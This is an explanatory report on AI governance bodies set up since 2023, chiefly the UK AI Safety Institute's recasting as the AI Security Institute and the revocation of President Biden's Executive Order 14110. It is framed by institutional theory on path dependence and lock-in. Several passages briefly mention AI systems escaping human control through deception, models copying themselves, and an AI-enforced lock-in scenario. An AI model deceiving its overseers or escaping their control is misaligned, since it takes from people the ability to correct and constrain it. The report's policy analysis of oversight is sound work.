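# AI governance bodies founded quickly since 2023 and their early reversals

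## The new AI governance bodies and what counts as a reversal

Since 2023, governments in Europe, North America and Asia have created public bodies and laws to deal with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often within months of announcing them. Many of these then changed almost as quickly. Ministers gave institutes new names and tasks, legislatures delayed the start of companies' duties, and a new US president revoked his predecessor's main AI order on inauguration day.

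The burst of activity followed the release of ChatGPT by the American company OpenAI on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser converse with a large language model, a program that produces text after learning patterns from a vast amount of it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, put out a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. By early November both the UK and the US had announced new institutes. The main cases, by date of founding, are these:

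- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI, which President Trump revokes in January 2025.
- November 2023: the UK launches its AI Safety Institute, which becomes the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
- November 2023: the US Commerce Department announces an AI Safety Institute of its own, which takes a second name in June 2025 and a third in autumn 2026.
- May 2024: Colorado's governor signs a law on high-risk AI systems, which the state changes before it takes effect.
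- August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force, with rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many distinct tasks and serve in many products). The EU publishes its first amendment in July 2026.
- November 2024: an international network of AI institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs a law on the most advanced models, which the state also changes before it takes effect.

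The institutes on this list were a new kind of public body. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of human control over AI, describes them as state-backed technical bodies that test and assess advanced systems before or alongside their release. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it.

What has happened to these bodies and laws bears on whether institutions made in haste tend to last. If they do, a badly drawn definition or a weak mandate from 2023 could shape the handling of AI for decades. If a new minister can quickly undo them, it is easy to fix errors but also to remove safeguards that work. Some writers on AI policy expect the arrangements to last. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of AI policy in Africa, argues that governance arrangements are difficult to reverse once established, and that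 African governments should therefore act soon, since only one of them takes part in the international network. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the phrase "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models. The expectation comes from an older literature about institutions in general.

### Critical junctures and path dependence

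Political scientists who study institutions over long periods often divide history into long stable stretches and short open ones. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) define the open stretches, or critical junctures, as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome under study than before or after. The usual economic, ideological and organisational constraints loosen during these periods, giving powerful people more options.

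The definition applies to one institution at a time. The same year can be a critical juncture for a country's party system and an ordinary year for its form of government, so the claim that 2023 was a critical juncture "for AI" is too vague to check unless the body or rule is specified. A juncture can also end without change, as when leaders seriously consider a different arrangement and then return to the old one. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that comparisons that omit these near misses will be biased.

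A critical juncture has to be brief compared with the process it starts. A decade may count as one for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome a year later. By that standard, nobody can yet know whether 2023 and 2024 were a critical juncture for any AI body, because not enough time has passed for the long period of stability that would make them one.

Capoccia and Kelemen use the side of the road on which people drive as one example. Economists had used it to show how drivers copying one another might settle on left or right more or less by accident. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe officials often made the choice. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794 after some years of confusion, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and several other countries.

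Path dependence is the usual explanation for why such a choice lasts. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguished a loose use of the term, in which earlier events merely affect later ones, from a strict one, in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely. In the strict use, switching to an alternative that was once easy to adopt keeps getting harder.

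He explains the logic with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw moves one colour's share from a half to two thirds. By the hundredth draw the urn holds 101 balls, and adding one more changes the share by less than one percentage point. The mix settles down, but it could settle at almost any proportion, and which one depends mostly on the luck of the early draws.

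People develop specialised skills, working relationships and plans around a political rule or office on the assumption that it will last, which makes it harder to reverse. An AI institute can accumulate these too. According to *Signals in the Noise*, the UK institute has won enough trust from the leading laboratories to take part in testing their models before release, which no other independent body has achieved. A government that closed the institute would have to earn that trust again.

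Pierson thinks politics is more prone to this than markets are. No competitor drives an agency that performs badly into bankruptcy, and voters find it hard to tell whether an agency is doing well. A politician who changes course usually faces the drawbacks immediately, while the benefits go to a later office-holder. The people who design agencies may also deliberately make them hard to change, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day.

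He also makes an exception for cases where switching takes little effort and the main difficulty is getting everyone to move together. A government can then use its authority to jump from one path to another, as Britain did when it went over to metric units. A testing institute in its second year looks more like that case than like a pension system with millions of claimants. Read carefully, then, the theory implies that reversals will be easy at first and get harder as a body ages, so a body that a minister redirects after fifteen months is weak evidence against it.

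### Lock-in

Longtermists, who hold that decisions should give heavy weight to effects on the far future, worry about much longer spans. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), compares history to molten glass. Society can still take many shapes, but at some point the glass may set, and its shape, fine or deformed, would then be very hard to change. It might also shatter. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes the passage and calls three of the claims behind it contentious: that society is fairly plastic at present, that people can shape its future values, and that history runs from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity".

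MacAskill calls the rigid state lock-in. It differs in scale from entrenchment, in which a body or rule becomes hard to undo for legal or practical reasons. An entrenched agency may last a few decades before a determined government abolishes it. Under lock-in, values or institutions persist for a very long time, and the people living under them can hardly change them. In a later essay for the research group Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. He grants that there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence.

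The mechanisms in the essay are very different from an office of civil servants. In the central mechanism, a dominant power builds an artificial general intelligence to enforce a constitution, puts the police and the military under AI systems loyal to it, stores copies in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. None of the bodies listed above has anything like this.

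The link to present institutions is an idea MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years may use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty, until its position is close to permanent. He offers the American founders as a possible example, since their liberal values have lasted over 250 years in modified form and might last far longer if a future AI-run order adopted them. The argument depends on an initial period of security. If governments routinely remake their AI institutions every two years, the process never begins for those institutions, though it could still begin elsewhere, such as with whoever controls the most capable systems.

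MacAskill also cares more about whether values persist than about whether a particular regime does. The same priority makes sense for a safety institute, because it could keep its building and staff while its purpose changed completely, and a list of surviving organisations would not show the change.

### Founding intervals and five kinds of reversal

Comparing haste with durability requires measuring both. The founding interval measures haste. It is the time from the first public announcement of a body or rule to its legal existence or first operation. If a minister announces an AI testing office in March and it opens in September, the interval is six months. For laws, the choice of end point can make a large difference, because a duty may take effect two years after the legislature passes it.

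A reversal is any of five changes, and they differ so much in weight that the bare word says little. Invented examples show the range:

- A new name: the "Bureau for AI Safety" becomes the "Bureau for AI Standards", with the same staff doing the same work.
- A new remit: a bureau that used to study bias in hiring software now studies only cyberattacks.
- A loss of money, staff or independence: a minister halves the bureau's budget, or starts approving its findings before publication.
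- A postponement: the legislature moves the start of a reporting duty from 2026 to 2028.
- Abolition or repeal: a new government closes the bureau, or the legislature strikes the law from the books.

Calling a change a reversal does not imply that it was wise or unwise. A postponement, for example, may give officials time to write standards that companies need to comply.

A new name alone is weak evidence of a reversal, because a body's official label can change without its work changing, and its work can change before its label does. The Institute for Government's *Public bodies*, an explainer by a British think tank, gives an example of the first from outside AI. Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment for the British armed forces, first appeared in the government's data on arm's-length bodies in 2020, listed as an executive agency, apparently without any major change in its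 finances, governance or work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, describes an example of the second, in which the UK institute's mandate narrowed towards national security before the new name made the shift formal. A rename may even be what allows a body to survive, if it lets a new government keep a useful team while dropping its predecessor's slogan. Better evidence of a reversal comes from the written remit, the budget, who approves publications, and whether the staff still do the same work.

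This report uses "recasting" for cases where an organisation survives but both its name and remit change. Political scientists call the change of purpose "conversion". Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, define conversion as the new use of rules that formally stay the same. They cite the YMCA, which began with a mainly religious mission and over many years became a broad community organisation. Recasting an AI institute goes a little further, since the government usually announces the new purpose.

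### Legal forms and who can undo them

How easily a body or rule can be reversed depends partly on its legal form. Legal forms differ mainly in how many veto points they have, meaning people or assemblies whose consent is needed for a change.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | Veto points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial decision | The responsible minister or the cabinet | None outside the government |
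| Executive order (US) | The sitting president, by a new order | None for the president |
| Statute | The legislature, by a new statute | Each chamber, and in the US normally the president or governor |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | All three institutions |
| Voluntary agreement | Any party, by leaving | None |

UK ministries create executive agencies "by administrative action rather than legal instrument", according to *Executive Agencies*, the government's guide for departments. An executive agency has its own chief executive, but it remains legally part of its department and the minister sets its strategic objectives. A team inside a ministry without agency status is even less separate. At the other end, bodies such as the National Audit Office are outside the government and get their money directly from Parliament, as the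 Institute for Government explains. A body has a statutory footing when it exists under an act of a legislature, which gives it more protection than a minister's decision can.

An American executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes or revokes it. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for the US Congress, describes a policy that presidents reversed three times. In 1992 the first President Bush ordered most federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union. President Clinton revoked that order in 1993, the second President Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and President Obama revoked the second Bush's order in 2009. Congress can stop this cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia. A president who wants to change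 those terms must then follow the procedure in the statute.

Amending an EU regulation requires more people to agree. The Commission, the EU's executive, has to propose the change, and then both the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, have to accept it. For a law like the AI Act, the Council needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. That is demanding but well short of unanimity, and the procedure allows all three institutions to move quickly when they want the same amendment.

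Voluntary agreements have the least protection against reversal, because a developer that lets a public institute test its models can stop unless a contract or law requires it to continue.

Veto points protect a rule's text better than its effect. Richards reports that Congress repeatedly barred spending on a legal unit that President Roosevelt's 1943 order provided for, so the order could remain formally in place while the unit had no money. Mahoney and Thelen build a more general prediction on this gap between text and practice, based on whether an institution's defenders can block change and how much discretion officials have in applying its rules. Where blocking is hard, opponents will tend to replace strict rules and convert loose ones to new purposes. Where blocking is easy, they will tend to add new rules on top of strict ones, while loose ones drift.

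Drift happens when circumstances change and nobody updates a rule to match. For example, a law might cover only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less, the law will cover fewer and fewer dangerous systems. None of the five kinds of reversal would include this change.

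## The UK AI Safety Institute and its change to a security institute

The UK institute exists by ministerial decision. Ministers formed it in 2023 from a team they had announced a few months earlier for a rather different job. In 2025 a minister from another party renamed it and narrowed the list of subjects it covers, neither of which required a vote.

### From taskforce to institute

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce as part of a review of its security and foreign policy. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models. The funding followed on 24 April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* is mostly about the expected benefits to the country, from domestic AI capability to better public services. The taskforce was to spend its £100 million on infrastructure and public procurement, with the first pilots due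 within six months. The document presents safety mainly as a way to win the trust that adoption would require.

By June the taskforce's emphasis had moved towards safety. Sunak was preparing to host the first global summit on AI safety, and on 18 June his government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI, as the taskforce's chair. The UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research ahead of the summit would now be a key focus. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models.

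On 7 September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" being the industry's word for the most advanced current models. Ministers told MPs and peers that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). On 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit (the first of a series), Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute. The government said the launch put the taskforce "on a permanent footing" (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

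The institute inherited the taskforce's team, chair and advisers, but only part of its remit. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that policy officials in the science ministry kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability, which ministers had stressed in April. The organisation's role had therefore changed once in its first eight months. The Center for AI Safety, in *National Institutions for AI Safety*, remarked on the "bevy of names" but thought the purpose had always been to evaluate, discuss and mitigate the risks of AI. That description is fair from June onwards but does not fit the April announcement.

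How long the founding took depends on which announcement is counted as the start. Sunak first announced an institute in a speech to the Royal Society on 26 October, seven days before the launch (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*; Bracknell News, *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*). The launch came 192 days, a little over six months, after the £100 million announcement, and between seven and eight months after the March announcement. The seven-day figure mostly reflects a change of name, because Hogarth had been hiring since June. About six months is the fairer figure, and it is still very quick for a body that does original scientific research.

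### A start-up inside a ministry

The taskforce, which Hogarth liked to call a start-up inside government, was administratively an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that the department's top civil servant answered for the spending, its ministers answered to Parliament, and the Treasury's usual controls applied. The government did not need to pass legislation to set it up. It modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic and, as with that body, delegated authority to the chair to speed up decisions.

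Hiring was the harder part. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and exactly one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later the taskforce reported a research team with more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier, and by the end of October Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150. (Combined years are a flattering unit. Fifty of them could mean ten people with five years each.)

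The taskforce also borrowed people it could not hire outright. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping a post at Oxford, and the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. Outside groups did part of the technical work, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help.

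The institute got access to models by agreement with their developers. In June the leading companies had committed to give the taskforce early or priority access for research. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), representatives of ten countries and the EU met ten AI developers at Bletchley, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, to discuss joint work on testing. None of the developers took on a legal duty. Sunak said at the close that governments would probably need binding requirements eventually, but that for now they should move quickly without laws.

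*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, described a body with little power. The institute would not be a regulator, would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as safe. Companies had pledged to give the taskforce access, and the ministry promised only to seek the same for the institute. These limits probably helped the institute get started quickly, since companies have little reason to fight a body that cannot stop them.

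The ministry promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. It also described the institute as permanent, "established for the long-term". A later government could abandon either commitment without changing the law.

### What changed in February 2025

Labour won the July 2024 general election and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says Kyle "recast" it. The government's register entry, *AI Safety Institute*, lists the old body as closed that same day and gives a change of name as the reason. Parliament received a formal account ten days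 later, in a written statement and in a letter from Kyle (2025) to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee.

Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess risks from frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. In the letter, Kyle instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including "open" ones, which people outside the developer can download and run.

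Kyle then said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other programmes in the department would deal with bias, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Bias had been part of the institute's official remit since the launch, but the 2023 founding paper does not list freedom of speech, so only the exclusion of bias narrowed the remit.

| | November 2023 | February 2025 |
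|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | In scope | In scope, with more prominence |
| Ordinary crime | Cybercrime in scope | A dedicated team, shared with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | In scope | Left to other programmes |
| Loss of human control | In scope | In scope, according to Kyle's letter |
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
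| Legal form | Part of a ministry | Part of a ministry |

The 2023 paper had also listed psychological harm, manipulation and effects on democracy among the things to test for. Kyle did not say whether the institute would still test for these, and he announced no change to its budget. Of the five kinds of reversal, this was therefore a change of name and remit.

### Whether ministers downgraded safety

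Some observers thought that the government had given up on safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* used the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" and called the change a significant shift in the institute's mission. The timing made this view plausible, because three days before Kyle spoke, Britain and the US had declined to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris, with British officials citing national security and "global governance".

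The government maintained that little had changed. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and told MPs that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Hogarth agreed that the focus had been on security from the start.

Neither account is quite right. The magazine went on to describe the institute as dedicated to countering cyber threats, but the press release also mentioned work on chemical and biological weapons, and Kyle's letter discussed loss of control. The government's "always" conflicts with the previous government's founding paper, which listed societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four initial priority areas for evaluation.

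Hogarth's version is better supported if it refers to the team's daily work. Three of the first seven members of the taskforce's advisory board were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also places the narrowing of the mandate before the renaming.

Part of the disagreement comes from a change in what officials meant by "security". In 2023 the ministry defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack or theft. Under those definitions, a terrorist who used a chatbot to design a weapon was a safety problem. By February 2025 ministers were calling the same case a security problem, because it threatened the country. Much of the institute's work could therefore be relabelled from safety to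 security without changing. *AI Security Institute* (2026), by an OECD analyst, even describes the new name as reflecting a broader mandate that covers both safety and security, though it gives the wrong month for the renaming.

Loss of control is a better test of how much the institute changed than its new name is. This is the risk that an AI system acts in ways its human overseers can no longer constrain, and it most worried many of the people who had pressed for a safety institute. The press release of 14 February did not mention it. Kyle did in a letter ten days later, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In October 2025 the minister Baroness Lloyd listed risks from autonomous systems among the institute's subjects. On this evidence, the government downgraded the institute's work on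 fairness and kept its work on catastrophic risks. People who cared mainly about discrimination therefore had good reason to feel abandoned, much more than those who cared mainly about loss of control.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected on other grounds. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain meant to use frontier models in defence, according to her statement on the transition. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in such models and may be able to extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear these systems before they were ready, and asked for evaluations independent of industry partnerships.

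Khlaaf knew the organisation from its first months, having led a cybersecurity firm's work with the taskforce in 2023. The press release gave some support to the worry about industry, since it also announced a government agreement with Anthropic to find uses for AI in public services. However, a separate unit had negotiated that deal, and the institute had depended on companies' goodwill for access since June 2023, before its name changed. Khlaaf's criticism therefore applies to the original design at least as strongly as to the change.

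### The institute in late 2026

The institute still exists and is more prominent than it was in 2025. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, was interim director in early 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. By November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were its directors.

Its publications suggest that its work extends beyond crime. A December 2025 report found that AI systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for testing AI models.

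On 29 November 2026 the directors wrote to Andy Burnham, by then the Labour prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) reported that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could come to outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also warned that current safety methods have significant limitations and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he credited Sunak with founding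 the institute and called it a "global asset".

Praise from the other party gives the institute some informal protection. Funding does too, but it is less clear how much the institute receives. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that the Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The announcement does not give the institute's share, so these sums cannot be compared with the taskforce's original £100 million. Part of that £100 million was in any case for public procurement, which the institute never took over.

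Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that the institute has drawn top technical staff into government despite paying less than companies do. They call these staff its most critical asset and warn against spreading them too thinly.

The most serious disruption since the renaming came in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

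This episode does not fit any of the five kinds of reversal well. The institute kept its name, remit and formal status, but for two and a half weeks it risked losing the material its main work depends on because of a request from a government that has no authority over it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on privileged access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, and note that this would take a political decision to widen its remit.

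### The statute that has not come

Labour had promised to impose binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. Either would have made it harder for a later minister to change course. The institute could also have invoked a legal right of access when the laboratories hesitated in September 2026.

Ministers gradually moved away from the idea. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In October a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same reply. This does not fully answer the question, because a hospital regulator can check how a hospital uses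 a model but has no obvious way to examine that model before its developer releases it.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the coming session, contained no AI bill, as the IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) reported. The government instead spread AI measures across other legislation. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) gives the example of a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled environments.

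By the autumn, ministers were again discussing legislation, though mostly a different bill. On 12 October they said they would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to address loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

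In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable but found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether the model is safe. The ten gaps it listed include no statutory powers for model access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. It also proposed considering a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

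Burnham's announcements on 30 November partly met the committee's principles, as its chair, Byrne, said. The prime minister called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, and set up a cabinet committee on AI. The institute's new tasks are to publish details of proposed international standards and to offer its expertise to companies and other governments. As in 2023 and 2025, a minister could assign these tasks simply by announcing them. The only bill Burnham promised to pass was the cyber bill, with an amendment committing the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover its own services. At the end of November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

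## President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and its revocation

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the main American AI measure of that autumn. Like the UK institute, it did not rest on new legislation, but it reached much further, giving tasks to agencies across the federal government and placing a legal duty on private companies. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, 448 days after Biden signed it.

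The White House had announced on 21 July 2023 that it was drafting an order, so the founding interval was 101 days.

### What Biden ordered

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, and much of it consists of tasks with deadlines. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to launch a pilot of a shared computing service for researchers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, had 150 days to tell agencies how to use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for testing models. The 540-day deadline for setting up four more research institutes fell three months after the order was revoked.

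The order's most forceful part drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a high level of skill at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished parameters, how they guarded them against theft, and what they found in red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful behaviour.

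Nobody can be sure whether a model meets that definition before it exists. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order used a simpler threshold of more than 10^26 operations in training, where an operation is a single calculation such as adding two numbers. Probably no model had passed that threshold by October 2023. The EU's threshold for extra duties is ten times lower, at 10^25. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences, the order's threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26.

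The duty was limited to reporting. A company did not need permission to train or release a model, and it did not have to let officials test the model themselves. Biden told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly, which would have helped keep them from becoming outdated.

The Commerce Department kept roughly to the schedule. On 29 January 2024, 91 days after the signing, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies were about to start submitting their safety test reports and that the administration was also considering legislation.

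### Revocation and replacement

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Biden's AI order 59th, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons for the whole list concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but not AI. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* later put the total on the first list at 78 orders and memoranda.

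Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. Trump told the heads of two White House policy councils to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which told officials to review everything done under Biden's order, identify whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", and suspend, revise or rescind it where the law allowed. The order also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memos on federal use and purchase of AI "as necessary", and required a new action plan within 180 days. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, and the law firm Skadden (2025) summarised its focus as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control.

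Summaries often omit the review. The OECD (2026), in its catalogue of national AI policies, wrongly describes Executive Order 14179 as revoking Biden's order "and all actions taken under it". Trump's earlier order had already revoked Biden's, and neither of Trump's orders cancelled the agencies' actions wholesale. The first mistake is easy to make, since Trump also attributed the revocation to 14179 in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

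Trump left another of Biden's AI orders in place that day. Biden had signed the order, which covered AI infrastructure, on 14 January 2025, and it lasted until July, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack, a legal database.

### What happened to each part

Whether the order was "simply undone" therefore depends on what agencies did afterwards, and they treated its parts very differently.

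| Part of the order | What happened | Kind of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report on the largest models | Ended with the order | Abolition |
| Commerce rule to make the duty permanent | Still a proposal when Biden left office | None, as it had never taken effect |
| Chief AI officers in agencies | Kept | None |
| OMB memo on federal use of AI | Replaced in April 2025 | New name, narrower remit |
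| Homeland Security advisory board | Lost its members in January 2025 | Abolition in practice |
| Pilot of the research resource | Continued | None |

The reporting duty needed a regulation to give it a firmer basis than a president's instruction. On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a draft titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Developers would have notified the bureau every quarter of their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but raised the minimum network speed for clusters from Biden's provisional 100 gigabits per second to 300. Writing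 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* to using computing power as the trigger at all.

The draft rule on reporting requirements for advanced AI models came 317 days after the order and 131 days before the inauguration. It was still not final in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A new government that dislikes a proposed rule can decline to finalize it, whereas repealing a final rule normally takes another round of rulemaking.

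Trump revoked Biden's instructions but could not repeal the statutes behind them. Biden's requirement that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models also relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which President Obama declared in 2015. Trump confirmed in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House that this emergency remained in effect. A later president could issue similar instructions as long as Congress keeps the underlying laws in force.

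The rules for the government's own use of AI fared much better. Biden had told OMB to make every agency appoint a chief AI officer to promote the use of AI and manage its risks. He also wanted minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety, such as notifying those affected, letting them appeal to a human, and monitoring the system. OMB put both requirements into a memo, M-24-10, in March 2024.

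OMB issued the replacement memo, M-25-21, in April 2025, along with a new memo on purchasing. It kept the chief AI officers, the agencies' internal AI governance boards and the core safeguards, including testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight. It merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses into one "high-impact" category. The main cuts were the specific duties on equity and algorithmic discrimination. British ministers had made a similar cut to the UK institute's remit two months earlier.

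Biden's order built on an existing requirement that agencies keep inventories of their AI uses. Congress had set that requirement in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, so revoking the order could not remove it.

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had less protection, because its members were outsiders who could only give advice. Biden asked the homeland security secretary to set it up as an advisory committee on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The department named 22 members in April 2024, among them the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. In January 2025 the department's new leadership ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, so the board lasted about nine months.

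The National AI Research Resource, by contrast, may end up with a stronger legal basis than Biden's order gave it. This shared service offers academics computing power, data and models from federal agencies and companies. The order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot, and the foundation did so on time in January 2024, following the recommendations of a task force that predated the order. The pilot outlived the revocation. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to write the service into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, though a committee vote is only an early stage. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, argued that without such a service advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

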